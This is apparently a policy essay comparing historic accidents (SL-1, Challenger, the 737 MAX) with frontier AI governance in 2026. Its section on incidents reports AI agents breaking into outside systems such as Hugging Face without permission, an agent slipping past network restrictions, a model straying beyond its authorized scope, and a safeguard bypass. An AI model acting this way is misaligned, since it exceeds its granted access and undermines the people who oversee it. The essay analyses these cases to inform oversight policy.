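The investigating board blamed the contractor, Combustion Engineering, for running a reactor in poor condition, and the Atomic Energy Commission for leaving it unclear who should check it. In June 1961 Commissioner Robert Wilson told Congress that new reactors would not be able to start up when only one control rod moved, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024). Under this rule, one jammed rod or one maintenance worker's mistake is no longer enough to start a reactor. The commission also surveyed all 47 of the country's licensed reactors, limited how some of them could operate, and demanded detailed written procedures. Some reactors at the Idaho site stayed shut for two years.

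### Why the Army went on, and why it stopped

The SL-1 accident had little effect on public opinion at the time. Newspapers followed it for about two weeks, and most editors treated it as a regrettable consequence of progress. The manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse had expected a worse reaction. Walter Reuther, the president of the auto workers' union, used SL-1 to argue against a reactor near Detroit and lost. The deaths of three servicemen in the Idaho desert frightened people far less than the Three Mile Island accident did 18 years later, which killed no one but happened near where families lived. SL-1 did appear regularly in the antinuclear books of the 1970s and 1980s.

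The Army briefly shut down its reactor in Greenland to review the controls, but otherwise carried on. A month after the explosion it delivered its next prototype, ML-1, which was small enough to travel by truck, to the same Idaho site. ML-1 first made electricity in September 1962, but it leaked and its welds failed. It ran for only 664 hours in total.

Idaho National Laboratory dates the end of the Army's reactor program to 1965, when the Vietnam War forced the Army to choose between research projects, while the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) dates it to 1976. The dates probably differ because the Army gave up on truck-mounted reactors in the 1960s but kept using plants it had already built or ordered. One of these plants was on a barge, the Sturgis, which was in the Panama Canal Zone from 1968 to 1976, according to *Deactivating a floating nuclear power plant* (Milligan, 2024).

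In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview *Carroll H. Dunn*, Dunn, a senior Army engineer who worked to close the program, said the small reactors had no mission left once the barge was finished. The Army had suggested sending the barge to Vietnam, but the American ambassador refused for political reasons. Dunn also said that an oil-fired plant would have been cheaper anywhere on earth because of the restrictions and safety precautions that nuclear power required.

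Idaho National Laboratory reports that the reactors seemed cheaper than conventional plants over their lifetimes but much more expensive to buy. A 1964 analysis, however, put ML-1's ten-year cost at about ten times that of a diesel plant. Dunn's account fits the timing better than any that starts from the explosion, since the program lasted another 15 years. SL-1 may have contributed indirectly to the program's end, because it led to some of the precautions that made small reactors expensive. But the Army had diesel fuel as a substitute from the beginning.

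### Fourteen cases and four conditions

People usually explain why a program ended or survived by one of four factors: whether something else could do the job, whether the government could decide alone, whether the accident hurt bystanders, and whether the program made economic sense. The table applies all four to the main cases, though several entries are debatable judgments. "Not needed" means the government wanted the program for security or prestige and did not expect it to make money.

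| Case | Substitute existed? | State alone decided? | Bystanders harmed? | Economic case sound? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R101, 1930 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Termination |
| Akron and Macon, 1933 and 1935 | Yes, by 1935 | Yes | No | Doubtful | Large airships terminated; blimps kept |
| Hindenburg, 1937 | Nearly | No, needed US helium | No | Doubtful | Termination |
| R-16 missile, 1960 | Partly | Yes | No | Not needed | Stand-down |
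| SL-1, 1961 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Continued; closed in 1976 over cost |
| Thresher, 1963 | No | Yes | No | Not needed | Narrowing |
| Palomares and Thule, 1966 and 1968 | Yes, for the alert flights | No, needed host countries | Yes | Doubtful | Alert flights ended; bombers kept |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | No | Yes | No | Not needed | Stand-down |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | No | Frightened, not injured | Only for existing plants | No new orders; most plants kept running |
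| Challenger, 1986 | For satellites | Yes | No | No | Narrowing |
| Long March 3B, 1996 | For its customers | No | Yes | Yes | Narrowing |
| V-22 Osprey, 2000 | Disputed | Yes | No | Doubtful | Stand-down |
| Concorde, 2000 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Retirement |
| Columbia, 2003 | For crews | Yes | No | No | Retirement |

Whether a program ended after an accident correlates best with whether it had a substitute. This also helps explain which part of a program ends. The shuttle lost its satellite launches because rockets could do them, and the Air Force gave up its alert flights because missiles could do the job. Thresher and Apollo had no substitute, and both programs recovered. SL-1 is the clearest exception, since diesel generators were available throughout and the Army took 15 years to choose them. R101 also fits poorly, for the reasons above. Whether a substitute exists is also partly a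 political choice. The V-22's supporters, for example, blocked a replacement helicopter.

The economic case matters mainly when somebody expects the program to pay for itself. It counted heavily for Concorde and for new American reactors, and hardly at all for Apollo. It does not explain why the shuttle, a poor bargain, got a new orbiter after Challenger, or why the Long March rocket, which was cheap, lost its American business.

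State control does not guarantee that a program will survive a fatal accident. Governments alone decided the future of the British airship program after R101, the US Navy's airships and the shuttle after Columbia, and they ended all three. When fewer parties can veto a decision, it is easier to restart a program, but also to stop it once the government loses interest.

Harm to bystanders is the weakest predictor of whether an accident ends a program. The Concorde crash killed four people on the ground, but there is little sign that their deaths influenced the decision to retire the aircraft. Harm to villagers at Palomares and Xichang had no more influence on the programs responsible.

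These conclusions depend on judgments made after the fact. We know that the Navy bought flying boats, which makes it easy to call them a good substitute for Macon, but it is much harder to say what an admiral should have thought in 1934. With 14 cases and four overlapping conditions, another reasonable set of entries would change some of the conclusions, though probably not the one about substitutes.

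### The programs nobody remembers

The table has another problem that better entries would not fix. Its cases are famous, and fame is related to the outcome because a program that loses a test pilot and then its funding is often forgotten.

A prototype of the US Army's Cheyenne helicopter crashed in March 1969, killing its pilot. Two months later the Army cancelled the production contract because the manufacturer had not fixed technical problems in time, and in 1972 it ended the program. It could use the cheaper Cobra helicopter in the meantime. The Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, killing six crew and eight people on the ground. The Soviet Union still put it into passenger service in 1977, but ended the service after seven months, following another crash that killed two of the crew.

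Far more programs end without any fatal accident. President Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered airplane in March 1961, less than three months after the SL-1 explosion killed three men, while the reactor program that included SL-1 continued. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had been working on the airplane since the 1940s, partly at the same site in Idaho, and nobody had died in a reactor accident. Government auditors at GAO found that the Defense Department had not given the project timely guidance, and the department agreed that slow decisions and constantly changing goals had hurt it. Many of the General Electric staff who lost their work on the airplane went on to clean up SL-1.

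This affects how to read the survival of the famous programs. Suppose a government starts 100 programs and cancels 60 over cost before they carry anyone. Of the remaining 40, 15 have a fatal accident and 13 of those recover. Someone who studies only the accidents will find that 87 percent of programs survive them. But fatal accidents happen mostly to programs that have already built something and put people in it, and these have usually won several budget fights, so they would be hard to stop for any reason.

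To measure the effect of the accidents, we would have to compare the 15 programs that had a fatal accident with the 25 that got equally far without one. If three of the 25 ended in the same period, the accidents made almost no difference. If none did, the accidents may explain both endings. No one seems to have made this comparison for national-priority programs, and it would be difficult because it requires a list of programs drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

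Airships were already in decline when the Hindenburg burned. Britain had scrapped R100, the US Navy had stopped building large airships, and Pan American was preparing to fly passengers across the Atlantic by airplane. Many people believe that the fire alone ended the airship because newsreel cameras filmed it.

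## What protection frontier AI has now

In 2026 the American government was far more committed to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, than it had been to large airships by 1937. A few private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, build nearly all the American models. President Trump says the country must stay ahead of China in this field.

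That meets half the definition of a national-priority program. The other half is government funding to match, but private investors pay for most frontier AI. The government can encourage these companies, buy from them and hinder them, but it doesn't own what they build.

### What the administration has promised

Trump planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026 but called off the ceremony a few hours before. The draft invited companies to let the government screen their models before release. Trump said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

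President Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It lets companies voluntarily give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The order expressly rules out a mandatory license, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. It also calls for the government to enhance "our global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2026).

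On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Within two days Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Axios. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology, the Associated Press reported.

That same day he announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* describes it as self-policing.

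On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do about them. It will also review how agencies learn about hacks and other failures, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Rogers Commission also had 120 days and also worked for a president who had already promised to continue the program.

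Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is another of the force's leaders. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Ferguson therefore has to police the companies he is supposed to help keep ahead. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict.

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance as a member. His best-known statement on AI is his February 2025 speech at the Paris AI summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That year, House Speaker Mike Johnson backed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the House passed but the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1.

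China's government officially favors cooperation. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, which Beijing calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Days later, according to Cybernews, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. Such statements are weak evidence of what either government would do, but only the U.S. government openly describes AI as a race it has to win.

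### Customer and patron, but not owner

The Navy owned Thresher and NASA owned the shuttle, but the Pentagon is only one of the AI companies' customers. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and similar ones with OpenAI, Google and xAI around the same time. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, about 400 times the value of its Pentagon contract, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026).

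The government helps AI companies in ways other than contracts. It has tried to speed up permits for data centers, is lending money to restart reactors whose power AI companies want, and restricts China's access to the most advanced chips.

The chip policy doesn't fit very well with talk of a race. The United States did not offer Saturn V engines to the Soviet Union in 1967, but in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted the H200 shipments. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who depend on American chips are easier to manage.

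### The government against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The negotiations failed, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which let him exclude its products from military contracts. It was the first time the government had publicly applied that label to an American company, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

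Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California threw out one designation. The judge found that the law did not support it and that the government was unconstitutionally punishing Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might interfere with a system, whereas the first concerns adversaries, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). So the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It pointed to one agency where Claude would not answer some questions from researchers, and to Anthropic's complaint that a possible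 military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon feared losing lives if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required malicious intent.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

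The second conflict began on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out mandatory licenses. The Commerce Department used its export powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but it called the technique narrow and said other companies' models could do the same things without it.

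The government lifted the controls on 30 June, nearly three weeks later. Fable 5 became available to the public again, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never released widely, became available only to vetted American organizations. The Russian site The Geek, citing Politico, reported in *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* that Anthropic agreed to look harder for risks, cooperate with the government on new releases and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the approval would strengthen American leadership in AI. Critics had complained that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI agreed to a similar request to limit the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, but said such oversight should not become the long-term default.

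The government can shut down a private company's model in an afternoon, but it can't restart one by itself, because the company has the staff and the machines. NASA controlled both the pause and the restart of the shuttle. With frontier AI, either the government or the company can stop the work, and they have to agree before it resumes.

The two disputes also suggest that the government protects the national effort more than any one company. Anthropic was one of the six companies that signed Trump's accord, four days after the appeals court ruled against the company and a day before the Pentagon's 30 September deadline for ending all its work with Anthropic. The national effort did not depend on Anthropic, since the Pentagon could buy models from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it did not depend on the Pentagon either, and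 still managed what Adevărul calls the largest share offering ever.

Nvidia got very different treatment. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump and Vance pressed the board to take him back, and it did so 11 days later, Lau and colleagues report. Huang had spent months building a close relationship with Trump, which alone may explain the difference. But most AI companies would also struggle to replace Nvidia's chips quickly, whereas they compete with one another to sell similar models. Being hard to replace seems to protect companies for much the same reason that it protects programs.

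### A trial without deaths

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, had reached outside systems without permission during tests or training. The most serious case involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably caused it. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, some dating to April, and reported a fourth case in September.

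No deaths have been reported from these incidents. By early November, those disclosed had caused neither widespread deaths nor damage above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Families have, however, blamed chatbots for individual deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility but introduced parental controls the following month, and it kept offering ChatGPT.

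The companies' responses to the 2026 incidents were close to stand-downs, though most were partial. The table also includes the government's June shutdown for comparison.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nearly three weeks in June | Commerce Department |
| OpenAI | Some training of its newest models for release | Two weeks | OpenAI |
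| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Most remaining work in which its most capable models use software tools | Until it trusts new safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | OpenAI |

The August intervals come from two company posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The last two rows date from late September. The Press Trust of India tied the broad pause to an agent that got past network restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

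The August pauses hardly interrupted sales. OpenAI began releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released an improved Fable on 1 September, the day after it described its own pause. A company that stops alone risks losing customers to competitors that continue. NASA did not have this problem because no other American agency was flying astronauts.

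The companies investigated themselves first. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This resembles the Stever panel that oversaw the shuttle's new boosters, except that the companies chose to accept these evaluators and could presumably reverse that decision.

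The government apparently ordered no halt. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Trump's accord and task force followed in the autumn, and neither required anyone to stop anything. In June, by contrast, the administration had cut off everyone's access to two models over a reported flaw that had caused no known harm. The difference may be due to the legal tools available. Export law lets the government control who may use a model, but it is harder to apply to an accident inside a company's own testing.

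### Congress, the states and the voters

In mid-September Congress was nowhere near agreement on AI safety, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One of the bills, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report incidents and accept outside audits.

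On 3 November, the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to assess the causes of future incidents.

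New laws will be harder to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House have introduced bills that would pause the development of advanced models until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Both bills are still in committee. Tighter limits on chip sales to China are more likely to pass, since Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding them to the annual defense bill.

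States have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review predicts that the new Congress will leave these laws in place, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed.

It is less clear how much AI mattered to voters. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News (2026), using its own exit polls, attributed the election result mainly to the economy. Voters also passed dozens of local measures to restrict data centers, about 33 by Landes's count and more than 40 by Crowell & Moring's. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm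 Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) counts 21 of them in Ohio. Landes attributes the votes mostly to electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

These objections matter even if they have nothing to do with AI safety. Data centers need land, power and local approval, so some of the same kinds of groups that held up civilian reactors can also hold up frontier AI. The V-22's contractors gained defenders by spreading their work over many districts, but data centers seem to have created opposition in some of the places that host them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the Democrats Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown beat Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many data centers, after campaigning on voters' unease about them. The technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, and OpenAI's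 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans.

Anthropic has meanwhile shown members of Congress its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the danger were foreseeable, imminent, and large enough to cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts reports that only the Commerce Department could act, and that it would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would give the government clear legal power to stop a dangerous model, but it would probably have prevented the shutdown Anthropic went through in June.

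## Would frontier AI absorb a disaster? The analogy tested

Frontier AI has not yet caused a disaster large enough to test the American government's commitment to it, so any prediction has to rest on precedent. After fatal accidents, governments have generally kept the programs they considered necessary, especially when nothing else could do the job. The American government says the country must win in AI, so it would probably keep AI development going after a disaster, with a pause and some new rules.

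The comparison with AI is the weak point of this argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of the writers point out that private companies dominate AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on, and two coauthors warn that nuclear history is a single case. Spacecraft, submarines and bombers add more cases, but governments owned nearly all of those too.

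### The case that AI would survive

NASA lost three crews and flew again each time. Air Force accidents scattered plutonium over Spain and Greenland, but the service kept its bombers and nuclear weapons. In each case officials were thinking of a rival or needed the technology for a job that nothing else could do. American officials now talk about China the way their predecessors talked about the Soviet Union.

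The United States might also lose more by stopping alone now than it did in 1967. Soviet crews were not flying during most of the Apollo stand-down, whereas Chinese companies could train new models throughout an American pause. In one model of technology races that Hatz describes, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Such competitors also have the most to lose by stopping.

The government could respond to public anger without giving up AI. Because AI companies sell similar models, it could shut down the responsible company's models, as it did with Anthropic's in June, and let the rest of the industry keep working.

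### The case for curtailment

The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) expected "a near shutdown of AI research" if the media could pin millions of deaths on an AI lab. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2022, answered a popular argument that an AI disaster would change little because governments had learned little from Covid-19, which had killed millions of people. lc replied that a pandemic is a natural event, while a company would have caused the AI disaster, so politicians and reporters would have someone to blame. The large technology companies were also already unpopular.

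lc's main precedent was Three Mile Island, a poor one because orders for reactors had collapsed years before the accident. The Just Security article of 2025, which warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment", has better ones. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, it reports, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan halted its plans for new reactors, and Germany closed all 17 of its own. The article's authors want the United States to lead in AI and fear that a public backlash would let China overtake it. In their view, rivalry makes a disaster more costly without making the public more forgiving.

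Fukushima is strong evidence that a government can turn against a technology it had planned to expand. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the accident made it abandon a recent extension of its reactors' operating lives. Japan has restarted more than a dozen reactors since 2015. The Soviet Union restarted the three undamaged reactors at Chernobyl within 20 months of the accident there, and the last of them ran until 2000.

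One reader of lc's post objected that a small disaster was more likely than a huge one and would not bring strong regulation. Another pointed out that military nuclear work had largely escaped the restrictions on civilian power, so the AI equivalent might be a ban on ordinary people buying advanced chips while the big labs carried on.

lc also predicted that the response would resemble the one to the attacks of September 2001, with new agencies and larger intelligence budgets. That comparison helps the other side. American airliners were back in the air within days, and Congress gave the airlines $5 billion and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees less than two weeks after the attacks. Intelligence agencies with more money would probably buy more AI.

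### Five premises, applied to AI

Rivalry is the premise that fits AI best, and it may protect AI for longer than it protected Apollo. Kennedy's promise was fulfilled when the astronauts came home. AI has many uses and no single goal to reach, so leaders can't easily declare the race won and cut the budget. A shock could weaken the rivalry for a while. After the atomic bomb, American officials seriously proposed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one study in Hatz's review concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. A disaster might create a similar chance for cooperation between Washington and Beijing, but it could be just as brief.

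A more serious difference is that the government does not own frontier AI. After a disaster, courts could award enormous damages, insurers could withdraw cover and foreign regulators could ban the model, whatever the president wanted. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, observes that a regulatory backlash and a government bailout partly exclude each other, since officials are unlikely to cripple an industry they are rescuing. But they could let one company fail and support the others.

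An inquiry into an AI disaster might struggle to find a cause. Space shuttle engineers could measure the erosion on an O-ring and redesign the joint, but nobody can yet reliably identify the part of a large AI model that produced a harmful decision, and retraining may hide the fault without removing it. But investigators may not need to look inside the model if they can blame something around it, such as bad data, excessive permissions or a missing alarm.

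Before a disaster could halt AI development, someone would have to establish that AI was responsible. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for nearly five hours. A few days earlier, it had extended SMART, an AI tool that helps air traffic controllers reduce delays, to the whole country. Reporters immediately suspected SMART, and Markwayne Mullin, the head of Homeland Security, said "We're looking at that" (Tangermann, 2026, *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*). SMART's contractor denied any connection. The FAA ruled the tool out that evening (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

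Two days later the FAA said the cause was a flood of data on its old network, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and named two sites as possible sources (Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*). About 3,500 aircraft had landed safely. Engineers could trace this fault because network traffic is easy to count. If controllers had received subtly bad advice from SMART, the FAA could hardly have worked out in an evening whether SMART was at fault.

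AI companies can also offer a newer model as a remedy, an option NASA never had. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to reduce her epilepsy medication before she died. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking but said that it involved an older version and that newer ones recognize emergencies better, according to Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?*. The shuttle commissions took four to seven months to report. A company could replace a faulty model several times in that period, and many customers would accept the replacement as a repair, even though it would prove only that the model had changed.

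After a disaster, local opponents of data centers could add safety to their complaints, much as Suffolk County used evacuation planning against the Shoreham reactor. Investors would be more likely to defend the industry. A data center can run any company's models, so its owners could lease the space to a competitor if one AI company collapsed. They therefore have much more reason to fight a general ban on training than to defend a particular model.

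AI differs from the space program most in its likely victims. An AI failure in a hospital or a power grid could kill American voters, whereas the bystanders in the earlier cases were mostly villagers with no vote in the country responsible. Everyone who depended on similar systems would also have reason to feel endangered. Slovic's two warning signs, dread and unfamiliarity, probably apply to AI as much as to nuclear power.

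The public has nevertheless tolerated some deaths. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a British public inquiry heard that AI tools had helped attackers who killed more than 70 people worldwide. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so the figure needs confirming. The companies involved still sell their chatbots. People probably blame the attackers more than the software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

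The 737 MAX is a better guide to frontier AI than the shuttle is, because a private company built it and the government needed that company. Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners and a major supplier of military aircraft.

Boeing updated the old 737 to compete with a new Airbus because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing gradually gave MCAS more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor led MCAS to force down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, by the usual count.

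Regulators did not ground the aircraft after the first crash. The FAA reminded pilots how to override the software, and Boeing began work on a change. After the second crash, China grounded its fleet within a day and other countries followed, but the FAA waited until 13 March, three days after the accident. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. By then MCAS compared two sensors, and pilots had to train in a simulator. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

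The MAX is still in production, though Boeing replaced its chief executive and lost roughly $20 billion. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Congress tightened the certification rules, partly because Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee.

This is the strongest precedent for a private company absorbing a disaster, but it has limits. Airlines could not easily switch to Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill, whereas many AI customers can change suppliers within days. MCAS was also a small, separate program that engineers could understand and rewrite. The case suggests that foreign governments, which may not share Washington's interest in a company's survival, could be the first to stop its product.

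### Drift inside the AI companies

Barkett and colleagues study how organizations drift toward disasters, and have less to tell about how they recover. In their paper of September 2026 they examine Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, which they chose because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They look for four mechanisms that earlier research connects with the normalization of deviance:

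- pressure to produce
- false confidence from past success
- company structures that keep warnings away from decision-makers
- overseers who lose their independence

They then compare these mechanisms with what is publicly known about AI companies and find all four at once.

The strongest comparison is with Boeing. AI companies define, run and enforce most of their own safety tests, and the people who know enough to check them mostly work for them. If that is right, an independent commission would struggle to find members who understood the model but had no ties to its maker.

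The evidence that AI companies are drifting now is weaker. The paper makes a conceptual argument and contains no new measurements. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence, such as revised safety policies and resignations of safety researchers, also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. Because all three of their cases ended in disaster, they can't tell how often organizations under similar pressure avoid one. They also concede that AI companies are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was, and that their argument partly blurs the distinction between companies and governments.

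They sensibly propose testing whether a company is learning or drifting by checking whether changes to its safety policies follow new information about safety or its competitors' moves. Nobody has yet published the results of such a test, but the companies' successive policies are public.

Their most important point about recovery is that investigators could reconstruct all three accidents, and reforms followed. They fear that a very large AI failure might be neither survivable nor clear enough to learn from. lc had a similar doubt in 2022, and thought that an AI able to kill millions of people against its makers' wishes could probably kill everyone. The precedents can't help with that case because they apply only to accidents that leave behind a government, a company and some records.

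### Three possible disasters

The forecasts below assume that officials could connect the deaths to an AI system within weeks.

| Disaster | Closest precedent | The company | The model | The field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's chatbot kills dozens of its users | Uber's self-driving car, 2018 | Lawsuits; a small company might be sold | Withdrawn and replaced | Continues, with limits on some uses |
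| AI running a power grid fails and kills hundreds of bystanders | Boeing 737 MAX | New leaders, huge costs, perhaps a takeover | Withdrawn for good | A partial stand-down, then licenses for critical uses |
| AI used in military targeting kills civilians | The Minab school strike, 2026 | Keeps most of its contracts | Kept, with more checks | Little change |

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests for nine months and sold its self-driving business in 2020. The technology survived because Uber was easy to replace, and its competitor Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix that same year.

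Something similar would probably happen if an update led a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice and dozens of users died before anyone noticed. The company could restore an older version within hours. Its competitors would gain customers, but they might also want the matter closed quickly. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, Trout writes, embarrassing facts about both companies began to emerge, and other nuclear operators pressed them to settle. AI companies also share a reputation, so a settlement might keep the evidence from the public.

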